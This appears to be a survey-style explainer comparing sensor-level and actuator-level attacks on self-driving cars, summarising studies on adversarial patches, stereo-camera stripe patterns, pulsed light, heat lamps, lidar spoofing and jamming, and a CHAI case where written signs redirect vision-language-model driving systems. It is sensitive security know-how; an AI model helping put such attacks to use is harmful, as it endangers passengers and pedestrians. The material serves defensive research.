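# Sensor attacks and control attacks on self-driving cars: which are easier, and what researchers should assume

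## What can be attacked in a self-driving car, and what does "feasible" mean?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Sensors, including cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a satellite positioning receiver, collect data on the car and its surroundings. Computers use the data to decide what the car should do, and actuators carry out those decisions by turning the wheels, applying the brakes and controlling the motor. An attacker can target the sensors or the actuators, and *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual practice of dividing the research into these two categories.

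The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts automation into six levels by how much of the driving the software does. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) summarises them for security researchers. At Level 0, the car only gives warnings or brakes in an emergency. At Level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, while the driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human as long as it stays within a defined area, and a Level 5 car needs no human anywhere.

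Up to Level 2, safety depends partly on the human driver. The *Safety* page of the documentation for openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system from comma.ai, sets two main requirements: the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or a cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. At the strongest steering openpilot allows, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. That is not long, but an attacker who deceives openpilot's camera still has to cause harm before an attentive driver intervenes, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver to intervene.

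### One braking decision, from light to pressure

Suppose a Level 4 car comes up behind a van that has stopped in its lane. Light from the van passes through the camera's lens to an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixel values. Perception software searches the grid for objects, labels one a vehicle and estimates its distance, usually with help from lidar and radar. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Localisation software works out which lane the car itself is in, either from satellite positioning or by matching camera images against a detailed map.

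The next steps follow the standard architecture described in *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). "SoK" is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in security research. Tracking software follows the van from one frame to the next, and prediction software extrapolates where it will go. Planning software picks a manoeuvre, in this case braking, and control software converts it into numbers a machine can act on, such as a rate of deceleration.

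A car may contain as many as 70 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run some function of the vehicle, such as braking. ECUs exchange many of their messages over a controller area network (CAN), a pair of shared wires that Bosch began developing in 1983 to save copper. Every device on the network receives every message. CAN has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so any device on the network can send messages in another's name (Lesi, Juliato and colleagues, 2021, *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems*).

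The brake ECU acts on the request, a hydraulic actuator builds up pressure, and the car slows. Braking changes the next camera image, and the sequence runs again. This closed loop matters for attacks because an error in one frame may be corrected a moment later or may grow.

Software can brake a car only because the brakes respond to electrical signals. Full drive-by-wire also removes the mechanical link between the driver's controls and the machinery. Bosch says its present brake systems keep a rod from the pedal as a fallback, but it has driven a test car without the rod 3,300 kilometres to the Arctic Circle. In that design, two independent hydraulic actuators can each build the required pressure at all four wheels. Bosch expects more than 5.5 million vehicles to have brake-by-wire by 2030. Its product page *Act* describes similar protection for steering, with a second, independent loop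 that takes over after an electronic fault. This redundancy protects less against false commands than against broken parts, because two working actuators that receive the same false command will both carry it out.

Car makers commonly install gateways that filter messages passing between CAN and the networks that have outside connections, and some also add cryptographic authentication to CAN messages. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) describes a move from many small networks joined by a central gateway to "zonal" designs, where a few powerful computers communicate over Ethernet with a controller in each part of the car. It is unclear whether this move improves security. Serag (2025), in *SoK*, concludes that CAN is easier to secure than is commonly thought, and that the newer networks share most of the root causes of its insecurity.

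Some newer driving systems combine perception, planning and control in a single learned model, an approach Demontis and colleagues call end-to-end driving. The three steps are then hard to separate, but the system still takes in measurements and outputs commands.

### False measurements, false commands and the way in

A sensor should report a measurement *y*, and the driving software chooses a command *u*. A sensor-level attack turns *y* into *y + a*, where *a* is the error that the attacker adds. An actuation-level attack turns *u* into *u + d*. The notation also covers blocked signals, since an attacker who keeps a brake command from arriving has in effect set *d* to −*u*. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, used additive terms like these to model attacks on industrial plants. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety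 in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) uses the same form for a car's false sensor readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses it for steering, where the software chooses an angle α and the car steers at α + ε.

A successful sensor attack also ends in a bad command, but the driving software computes that command itself from bad data, and any stage between the camera and the brakes could have discarded that data. A control attack introduces the error *d* after all of those stages.

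In their attack model, Lesi and colleagues separate what an attacker falsifies from where the attacker is. The attacker may falsify the output of a sensor, a controller or an actuator, either by running software on that component or by sending messages from elsewhere on the network. An attacker can therefore get into the car through one component and falsify the output of another.

In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) imagine a thief who wants a vehicle to stop gently in order to steal it or its cargo. The thief takes over an ECU on the car's internal Ethernet, never touches CAN, and inserts pictures of stop signs or red lights into the video travelling from the camera to the driver-assistance computer. The attack begins with a network break-in, but it works by falsifying a sensor measurement, and the car's own software does the braking. Peri and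 Wool collected driving data with a Kia Niro and showed that an object detector recognised the inserted signs. They assumed the car would then brake, so the work is evidence only that a detector can be deceived.

The two distinctions together produce four cases.

| | Through the physical world, without entering the car's computers | From a foothold: control of a computer or wire inside the car |
|---|---|---|
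| **False measurement (*y + a*)** | Physical-channel attack: objects, light, lasers, radio or sound mislead a sensor | Digital falsification: the attacker changes sensor data after the sensor has produced it |
| **False command (*u + d*)** | Physical interference with an actuator: electromagnetic fields, force or heat disturb the device itself | Command injection: the attacker sends, changes or blocks messages to steering, brakes or motor |

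Rewriting the control software counts as command injection, because the controller then sends false commands. Physical interference with an actuator is on the list mostly for completeness. Lesi and colleagues include it in their model and note that its effect on the control loop resembles that of a compromised actuator ECU.

Peri and Wool sort the published attacks on vehicles into two main approaches, direct commands over CAN and manipulation of sensors from outside. These are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both what the attacker falsifies and how the attacker gets in, and either could explain a difference in difficulty. Someone who already has access to CAN may be able to forge a speed reading for the cruise control about as easily as a command to the brakes. In *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017)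 studied cars that follow one another closely by exchanging data, and they put false sensor data from inside the car and from outside it in one category. The controller receives invalid inputs in both cases, and the attacker's position mainly affects the resources the attack requires.

### What makes an attack feasible

We compare the feasibility of attacks by six factors: the access, equipment, skill, and knowledge of the target they require, how repeatable they are on a moving car, and how many cars one effort reaches. An attack can do well on some of these factors and poorly on others. Automotive security standards use a similar list to score attacks.

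The most obvious difference is the access each attack requires. A physical-channel attacker needs a spot on or near the road. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, treat as standard in this research the assumption that the attacker cannot touch the victim's vehicle or install software on it. Command injection requires access to the vehicle's internal systems, which may be easier to get than it sounds. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) lists mechanics, valets and renters among those who could reach the diagnostic port under the dashboard, and brief access may suffice. Attackers can also get in remotely through cellular, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth units.

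Xu and colleagues grade the equipment for sensor attacks by price (under $100, up to $1,000, or more), by whether it is larger than a mug, and by whether it works from more than five metres away. Stickers that mislead a camera fall in the cheapest band, and lasers that mislead a lidar fall in the most expensive. Equipment prices therefore vary widely even among physical-channel attacks, and only some sensor attacks are cheap.

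The skill an attack requires depends on the attacker's goal. Peri and Wool argue that stopping a car safely through CAN takes a deep understanding of how brakes, gears and engine control work together under changing road conditions. An attacker willing to wreck the car presumably needs less. Knowledge of the target is separate from skill, since a highly skilled attacker may still know nothing about a particular model. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker can observe only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Demontis and colleagues call the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst case. Control attacks can also rely on strong assumptions. One of the undetectable attacks reviewed in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited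 Adversaries* (2012) requires a detailed model of the system and access to every sensor and actuator channel.

Many sensor attacks are hard to repeat reliably. A printed pattern is fixed in advance, but the camera's view of it changes as the car moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate each attack on how precisely the attacker controls the error and on whether the error persists from frame to frame; an attack that works on fewer than 90% of frames cannot get their top mark for persistence. Peri and Wool estimate that stopping a vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds, so a false stop sign that appears in only one frame achieves little. Attacking several sensors at once is even harder. *SpecGuard* (2024), which proposes a way for robotic vehicles to recover from physical attacks, covers only attacks on one sensor, on the grounds that interfering with more than one on a moving vehicle is challenging.

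Attacks that require more difficult access can reach more cars. A doctored road sign may affect many of the cars that pass it, but only at that location. A device in a diagnostic port affects one car, while a remotely exploitable software flaw may exist in every car of a model. Cárdenas and colleagues observed that cyberattacks on industrial systems are cheaper and less risky for the attacker than physical attacks, are not limited by distance, and are easier to repeat and coordinate. There is no obvious reason this would not apply to cars, provided an exploitable flaw exists.

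### Easy to start, or easy to crash a car with

An attack can be easy to start and still rarely hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling one component of a car's sensing does not guarantee harm, because the error has to survive fusion and every later step before the car moves differently. They give the example of a lidar attack that creates a ghost vehicle. To cause hard braking directly, the ghost must appear close in front of the car, and placing a false object within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. Keeping a moving ghost at medium range is more practical, but this works only if the prediction software extends the ghost's path into the car's own. In command injection, the hard step is the first one, reaching CAN. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments on cars that attackers who can reach CAN can reliably issue commands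 that override the driver.

Some invented numbers show how the ranking can flip. Suppose a sensor attack starts successfully in 90% of attempts and then causes a crash 1% of the time, while a command attack starts successfully in 5% of attempts and then causes a crash 50% of the time. The sensor attack is 18 times as likely to start, but it causes a crash in only 0.9% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the command attack. Nobody has measured the real values of these four probabilities across the range of attacks and cars. Much of the disagreement over which attack is "easier" comes from people having different ones in mind.

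The argument that sensor-level attacks are easier than actuation-level attacks rests on access. A car on a public road has to take in light, laser reflections and radio waves from surroundings that its maker does not control. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, explains that because sensors turn physical stimuli into digital signals, physical signals can manipulate what they report. It adds that such attacks operate entirely at the physical layer and bypass traditional cybersecurity defences. The actuators, by contrast, receive commands from an internal network, and an attacker must break into that network or reach its wires before sending false ones. This is a strong argument about access, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an attack can be repeated on a moving car or how likely it is to cause a crash. It also does not apply to digital falsification of sensor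 data, which requires a foothold in the car's systems too.

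## What does it take to deceive a car's cameras?

The cheapest attacks on a car's cameras need only a printed pattern. Others need a lamp, a projector or a radio transmitter, and a few need brief contact with the lens.

### Signs, posters and patches

A neural network that recognises road signs relies partly on visual features that people ignore. An attacker can therefore search for a pattern that changes the network's output but leaves the sign legible to a driver. In the best-known example, in 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network misclassified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

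That network only had to name a sign in a cropped picture, but a car also has to find the sign in a street scene. Later attacks targeted systems that do both, which are harder to fool. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several of these attacks, including ShapeShifter, which produced stop signs that an object detector consistently reported as something else.

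Other attacks in their survey did not use signs. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. Posters on the road surface made other detectors detect objects that did not exist. A patch that looked like dirt on the road made a lane-centring system place the lane too far left, so it steered left. *π-Jack*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, targeted software that estimates distance from a single camera. Such software depends heavily on perspective cues, so an object at the roadside can distort its estimates.

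Printing a pattern is cheap, but finding one that works usually requires a copy of the target's neural network or a good substitute. A pattern tuned to one network often fails on another, as *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found when it compared patches against several designs of depth-estimation software. An attacker therefore mostly needs skill and knowledge of the target.

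A simpler attack may work on driving systems that include a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, because the model may treat the words on a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed misleading written instructions in view of AI systems that controlled drones and vehicles. The signs changed the systems' decisions in simulation and on a small robotic car. The attacker still has to find effective wording, a search the researchers automated. People passing by can also read the sign's message, which they could not do with a subtle sticker.

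### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at different positions in the left and right images, and the difference, called the disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away. The distance to the object is *Z = fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the lenses and *d* is the disparity in pixels. To find *d*, software has to match each point in the left image with the same point in the right one.

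Repeating patterns make this matching ambiguous because each stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes this with a matching cost *C(x, d)*, which is low when pixel *x* in one image closely resembles the pixel at disparity *d* in the other. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, *C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)* for any whole number *n*, so several disparities fit about equally well.

For example, suppose *fB* is 100 and the true disparity is 10 pixels, which puts the object at 10 metres. If the pattern repeats every 5 pixels and the software is off by one stripe, it gets a disparity of 15 or 5 pixels. The object then appears at 6.7 metres, about 3.3 metres too close, or at 20 metres, 10 metres too far away.

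Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that an attacker can control this error. They traced it to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. Their attack used simple repeating patterns that did not have to be tuned to a neural network. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they made real obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. The weakness is not limited to one product, since they also evaluated the attack on a second commercial camera (the Intel RealSense D435), two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

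The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. A 0.5-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The researchers tested higher speeds in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. An attacker on a real road would need to place or project a pattern in the camera's view, but would not have to touch the victim's car.

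It is less clear how simple the pattern can be. According to the University of Florida, a small pattern in the right place can be enough. But *DepthVanish* tested a small patch of plain repetition 7 metres from the camera, and the software estimated its distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The paper concluded that small patches need a more structured design. Both findings can be true if the result depends on the details of the pattern and the matching software, but then the attack takes more preparation than "black and white stripes" suggests.

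Stripes avoid one difficulty of an older attack because they can sit on an ordinary surface in the scene. *DoubleStar* (2021) required the attacker to aim strong light at the camera itself. It shone two projectors at a stereo camera so that a different light looked brighter through each lens. The software matched the two bright spots as one object and reported a false obstacle nearby.

Ordinary fences can cause the same errors without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix the problem even if they don't expect attacks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress doubtful depth estimates.

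### Projected and pulsed light

Light can change a sign's appearance without leaving a trace on it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the recognition software classified it as 80 km/h. Other researchers made patches that are inconspicuous by day and become active at night when the car's own headlights shine on them. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared laser reflections on traffic signs. People cannot see these reflections, but image sensors without an infrared filter detect them.

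Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which means they read an image row by row. Attackers can exploit this with LEDs that flicker fast enough for different rows to record different amounts of light, which puts stripes in the picture. The GhostStripe attack used such stripes to defeat sign recognition while the light on the sign looked normal to people. The attacker has to know something about the camera's timing, because it determines where the stripes fall.

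Attackers can also project images of whole objects. The security firm Kaspersky describes tests on Tesla and Mobileye driver-assistance systems in which researchers briefly projected images onto the road or showed them for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement. A projector works from a distance and leaves no evidence. However, the image has to last longer than the threshold manufacturers set to filter out brief false detections.

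Blinding a camera is less subtle than deceiving it, because the picture becomes obviously abnormal and the car can in principle recognise a fault. In 2016 Yan, Xu and Liu, best known for their tests on the radar and ultrasonic sensors of a Tesla, blinded a driver-assistance camera with LED and laser light.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, found a way to make some cameras produce a darker picture by shining more light at them. Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which combines a series of short and long exposures into one image that shows detail in both bright and dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays steady during the series. A pulsing light affects some exposures more than others, and the camera may combine them badly. The attacker needs a suitable flashlight and a clear line of sight but no knowledge of the camera's software.

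The effect varied widely across cameras. With a two-watt light 2 metres away in dim surroundings, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same strength, as were 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. When the baseline was randomly timed flashes instead of steady light, the share of iPhone frames that were at least 80% darker fell to 24.9%. A camera running without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so HDR cannot account for all of the disturbance.

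The only car in the study was parked and carried a comma 3X, the device that runs comma.ai's openpilot. The light was 3 metres directly in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. When an object stood ahead, openpilot's display showed a red blocked path without the light and no path at all with it. Domeke and colleagues did not examine openpilot's internal detections or test a moving car, so their results are evidence only that the light degrades the camera's picture.

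### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, which helps a car detect people at night or in fog. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) deceived three thermal cameras with a $20 ceramic heat lamp that people use to keep reptiles warm. The lamp emits no visible light, and a person more than about a metre away cannot feel its heat.

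The study describes three weaknesses. The first is in how the camera adjusts contrast. In the simplest method, it rescales each pixel's intensity *I* in proportion to *(I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min)*, where *I_min* and *I_max* are the lowest and highest intensities in the whole image. A very hot object raises *I_max* and pushes everything else towards the dark end. If the coolest pixel has a value of 20, a pedestrian 35 and the warmest pixel 40, the pedestrian is 75% of the way up the scale. If a lamp raises the maximum to 200, the pedestrian drops to about 8%.

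Thermal cameras normally use a non-linear adjustment that preserves more detail than a simple linear one, but it can behave like the linear one in scenes with a wide range of temperatures. At one typical camera setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three public datasets already met that condition.

The second weakness is in calibration. The camera regularly estimates its own background noise and subtracts it from later images. If a lamp is in view during calibration, the estimate includes the lamp's heat. The camera keeps subtracting that heat after the lamp has gone, leaving a dark shape that can last for minutes. The third weakness is a reflection inside the lens that produces a second image of the lamp elsewhere in the picture. When the researchers gave the lamp a human outline, detectors reported a pedestrian in both cases.

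| Effect on the thermal image | Distance between lamp and camera | Fastest test | Result at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real pedestrian fades | Car starts 50 m from the lamp, with the pedestrian beside it | 40 km/h | Detectors missed the pedestrian in 93–100% of cases with two cameras and 43–78% with the third |
| A false pedestrian remains after calibration | 0.5 m for two cameras, 3 m for the third | 40 km/h | At least 92%, 84% or 55% success, depending on the camera |
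| A reflection looks like a pedestrian | From 2.5 m to about 1 m | 2.5 km/h | 24–76% success, depending on the detector |

The first attack is by far the most practical of the three. The lamp can stand at the roadside, and the pedestrian fades by the same amount wherever the lamp appears in the picture. However, for one of the cameras in the 93–100% group, the researchers chose a contrast setting that triggered the weakness, to imitate a scene with varied temperatures. To leave a false pedestrian through calibration, the attacker has to hold the lamp close to the camera for 5 to 83 seconds, depending on the camera and the time of day. The attacker could do this while the car waits at a traffic light. The reflection attack requires a lamp so close to the vehicle that the researchers kept the speed down to avoid a collision.

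Adding an ordinary camera to a thermal one gave only partial protection. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two models that combine thermal and visible images by adding the lamp's effect to recorded driving images. Both models scored at least 0.94 out of 1 at detecting pedestrians under normal conditions, but the attack cut one score by 0.80 and the other by 0.31. For purely thermal detectors, a change to the signal processing reduced the loss from 50% to 4%.

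The attack in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) corrupts what the car perceives. The paper compares thirteen works on heat-based attacks and notes that most of the others use temperature or power readings to steal information from a car's computers.

### Sound, radio waves and tape

Some attacks disturb the camera's hardware. Cameras with image stabilisation use a motion sensor to cancel vibration, and in *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to give that sensor false readings. The stabiliser then corrected for movement that had not occurred, and the resulting blur made detectors miss or misidentify objects. The attack does not work on cameras without a stabiliser.

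Electromagnetic interference from a transmitter induces unwanted currents in the camera's circuits and corrupts the image on its way from the sensor to the computer. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, studied how such interference affects software that interprets traffic scenes. They used simulated interference because real attack data are hard to obtain, so their results indicate how badly a corrupted picture misleads the software but are little evidence of how easily an attacker could corrupt the camera of a passing car. Attacks with sound or radio waves need more specialised equipment than a sticker or a lamp, and they give the attacker less control over what appears in the picture.

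An attacker who can touch the outside of the car has a cheaper option, which is to put a particular kind of tape over a camera or a lidar. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this attack, which a group from Munich presented in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. Applying the tape takes only brief contact, and few owners inspect these sensors. A driverless taxi parked on a public street would be an easy target, though a fleet operator who regularly cleans and checks the sensors may find the tape before the next trip.

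### Aim, light, angle and time

A moving car makes almost all of these attacks harder. The most obvious problem with using a beam is aiming it. When Domeke and colleagues moved their light from 2 metres to 8 metres away from the iPhone, its effect on brightness fell by about 80%, and pointing it 30 degrees off axis reduced the effect by about 75%. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond roughly 10 metres. A car at 40 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.9 seconds.

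Ambient light restricts attackers too. The HDR attack barely works in daylight, where it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8% in simulation. Reflective patches need headlights and darkness, and the mirror attack needs sunlight. Heat attacks are an exception, since pedestrians faded in thermal images about as much by day as at night.

Printed patterns do not need aiming, but a pattern that causes errors at 20 metres may fail at 10, where it looks larger and the camera sees it from another angle. Attackers compensate by optimising the pattern over many simulated distances and angles at once. This made it possible for stickers and patches to work outside the laboratory, but it requires more preparation.

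The deception also has to last, because tracking software usually checks that a detection is consistent across several frames before letting it influence driving. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes attacks on object detection alone less effective. The cone that went undetected in 23% of openpilot's frames probably didn't disappear for long enough to fool a tracker, unless those frames were consecutive. The 0.5-second stereo attack is more worrying in this respect, because it lasted long enough to trigger braking.

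Heat lamps and tape avoid much of the difficulty. A heat lamp affects the whole picture, wherever the lamp appears in it. Tape moves with the car, so it stays in the same position relative to the lens at any speed. An attacker willing to walk up to a parked car and apply tape can therefore get a lasting effect, which is hard to achieve from the roadside.

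## What does it take to deceive lidar, radar and satellite positioning?

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors send out signals and wait for the echoes, unlike cameras, which only receive light. A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Both methods calculate distance from time, so an attacker can falsify a distance with a signal that arrives at the wrong moment.

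### How a false echo becomes a false object

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is *R = ct/2*, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. Each measurement gives one point, and a full scan combines these into a point cloud, which software searches for the shapes of cars and people.

When a lidar fires a pulse at a wall 60 metres away, the reflection returns after 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If an attacker's laser sends a stronger pulse that arrives after only 100 nanoseconds, the lidar takes the distance light travels in that time, halves it, and reports a point 15 metres away. Enough of these points in the right arrangement look like the back of a vehicle. The timing has to be very accurate, because an error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

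A lidar records each point in the direction it fired, so an attacker's false pulse can move a point nearer or farther along that line but not sideways. This is enough to hide a real object. The attacker can scatter the points that belong to a pedestrian so that they no longer form a human shape, or move them so close to the lidar that it discards them, as most lidars do with very short distances because they are unreliable.

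The earliest attack, in 2015, recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. A relayed pulse always arrives late, so the false object could not appear closer than the attacker's device. From 2017, researchers used a light detector to work out where the lidar was in its scan and predict its next pulses. This let them place points closer to the car than their device, but at first only about ten. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tried the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), Apollo's learned object detector made simple spoofing difficult, and the researchers reached a 75% success rate only with a more elaborate attack.

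Better optics and electronics later made such refinements less necessary. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points into the same model of lidar. Simulating a nearby vehicle takes only about 2,000 points, so they could fake a complete one without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

An attacker can also mislead the detector without a laser, by 3D-printing an object with a deceptive shape or putting ordinary objects in carefully chosen positions. This avoids the timing problem, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that such objects affect only a small area and depend on the detector's design.

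### What newer lidars changed

Nearly all early laser attacks targeted one product, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016, which fires in a predictable pattern. Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, six of them newer designs, and found that they could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. Another older lidar fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse creates a pair of points at the same distance. The newer designs have protections that manufacturers added to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

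The most common protection is timing randomisation, which varies the interval between pulses. An attacker who cannot predict when the lidar will fire cannot control the delay. Across the five lidars with this feature, the standard deviation of the error in a false point's distance ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. When the researchers modelled these errors, the success rate for creating a false vehicle fell from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%, depending on the detector's design.

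The data used to train the detector mattered even more. One design still reported the false vehicle in 90% of cases on average after training on one dataset, and in 100% after training on another. These versions could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, which also made them better at finding real vehicles that an attacker was trying to hide. Tuning a detector against one of these attacks may therefore make the other easier.

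Another protection is pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. On the one fingerprinting lidar in the study, only about 100 false points per scan got through. That was enough to make many detectors report vehicles that weren't there, but far too few to hide a real one.

Attackers responded with a less precise method, the high-frequency removal attack, which fires the laser so rapidly that at least one false pulse falls within every measurement. This scatters the real points to random distances, and the attacker doesn't need to synchronise with the lidar or know anything about its scan. In an outdoor test with an older lidar, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The car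 never crashed with the fingerprinting lidar, but it crashed in all ten trials with each of three other lidars, including one with timing randomisation, when the attack began at least 18 metres away.

Stronger fingerprinting would require more pulses, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If a lidar divides its power among *N* pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of what it was, so four pulses would halve it. Timing randomisation does not reduce range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future lidars.

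Software can also look for the attack, since a region full of random points rarely occurs naturally. Repairing the data is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as close to pure noise and proposes working from the full recorded light signal instead. A car without such a system could detect that part of its view is missing and slow down, but it still could not determine whether a pedestrian was there.

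### Hitting a moving lidar from the roadside

The difficulty of aiming was long the best argument against taking laser attacks seriously. At 100 metres, an error of one degree puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target. Researchers either tested stationary lidars or made aiming easier. In an experiment described in *Navigating Threats* (2024), the attacker's car and the victim's car drove at similar speeds, so the target stayed almost still relative to the laser. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving targets, and proposes malware inside the lidar as an alternative.

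This argument became much weaker in 2025. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by the infrared light the lidar emits, then turns to follow it. The device could track a lidar from 110 metres away, whereas an ordinary camera had failed to locate one even at 10 metres.

The researchers tested the device on a private road, where a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h. They used the device to try to hide a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane, from the car's object detector. One lidar had timing randomisation and another had fingerprinting. To attack the one with fingerprinting, they used a new method that fires the laser much faster, but only while the lidar is scanning the target, so the laser has time to cool.

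| Distance from car to pedestrian | Timing randomisation: missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h | Fingerprinting: missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

In the attack on the lidar with timing randomisation, the detector missed the pedestrian almost the whole time the car was between 70 and 20 metres away, a stretch that takes three seconds at 60 km/h. Braking from that speed takes about 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that noticed the pedestrian only then would probably not stop in time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

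In the fingerprinting results, the detector missed the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres about as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% "success rate" at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. Beyond 40 metres, the attack had a clear effect. The researchers attribute the weaker performance at close range mainly to their light detector, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses and so did not trigger the attack.

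The same device could also create false objects, but only on an older lidar with a predictable scan. It injected an average of about 1,000 points in the shape of a wall when the car was travelling at 60 km/h and was 20 to 30 metres from where the wall appeared to be.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with the open-source software Autoware and an older lidar. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable model of an SUV when it was not under attack, but drove into the model at 5 km/h when it was. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These closed-loop tests were slow, and a human drove in the fast tests, so the study did not include an attack on a car driving itself at 60 km/h.

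The device's parts cost about $2,300, and the researchers also used about $11,400 of general equipment. With some engineering work, hardware costing a few hundred dollars could replace the most expensive item of that equipment. The device is designed for a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and it tracks only one lidar at a time. Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since the attacker has to combine fast electronics, optics and automatic tracking.

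### Radio interference with the lidar's circuits

Electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar as well as a camera. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five lidars. Some signals disrupted the circuit that receives the reflected laser light. Others affected the sensors that monitor the lidar's health. In one case, the reported temperature jumped between −200°C and 150°C when the true value was around 40°C. The lidar then discarded its measurements as invalid.

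The interference removed points on all five lidars, but only two lost the whole point cloud. Two lidars shut down and had to restart, but only when the antenna was within 30 centimetres of one and 50 centimetres of the other. The attack could also create over 16,000 false points on the VLP-16. A weaker form of the attack shifted each measured distance by up to 10 centimetres, but five object detectors kept at least 92% of their normal precision.

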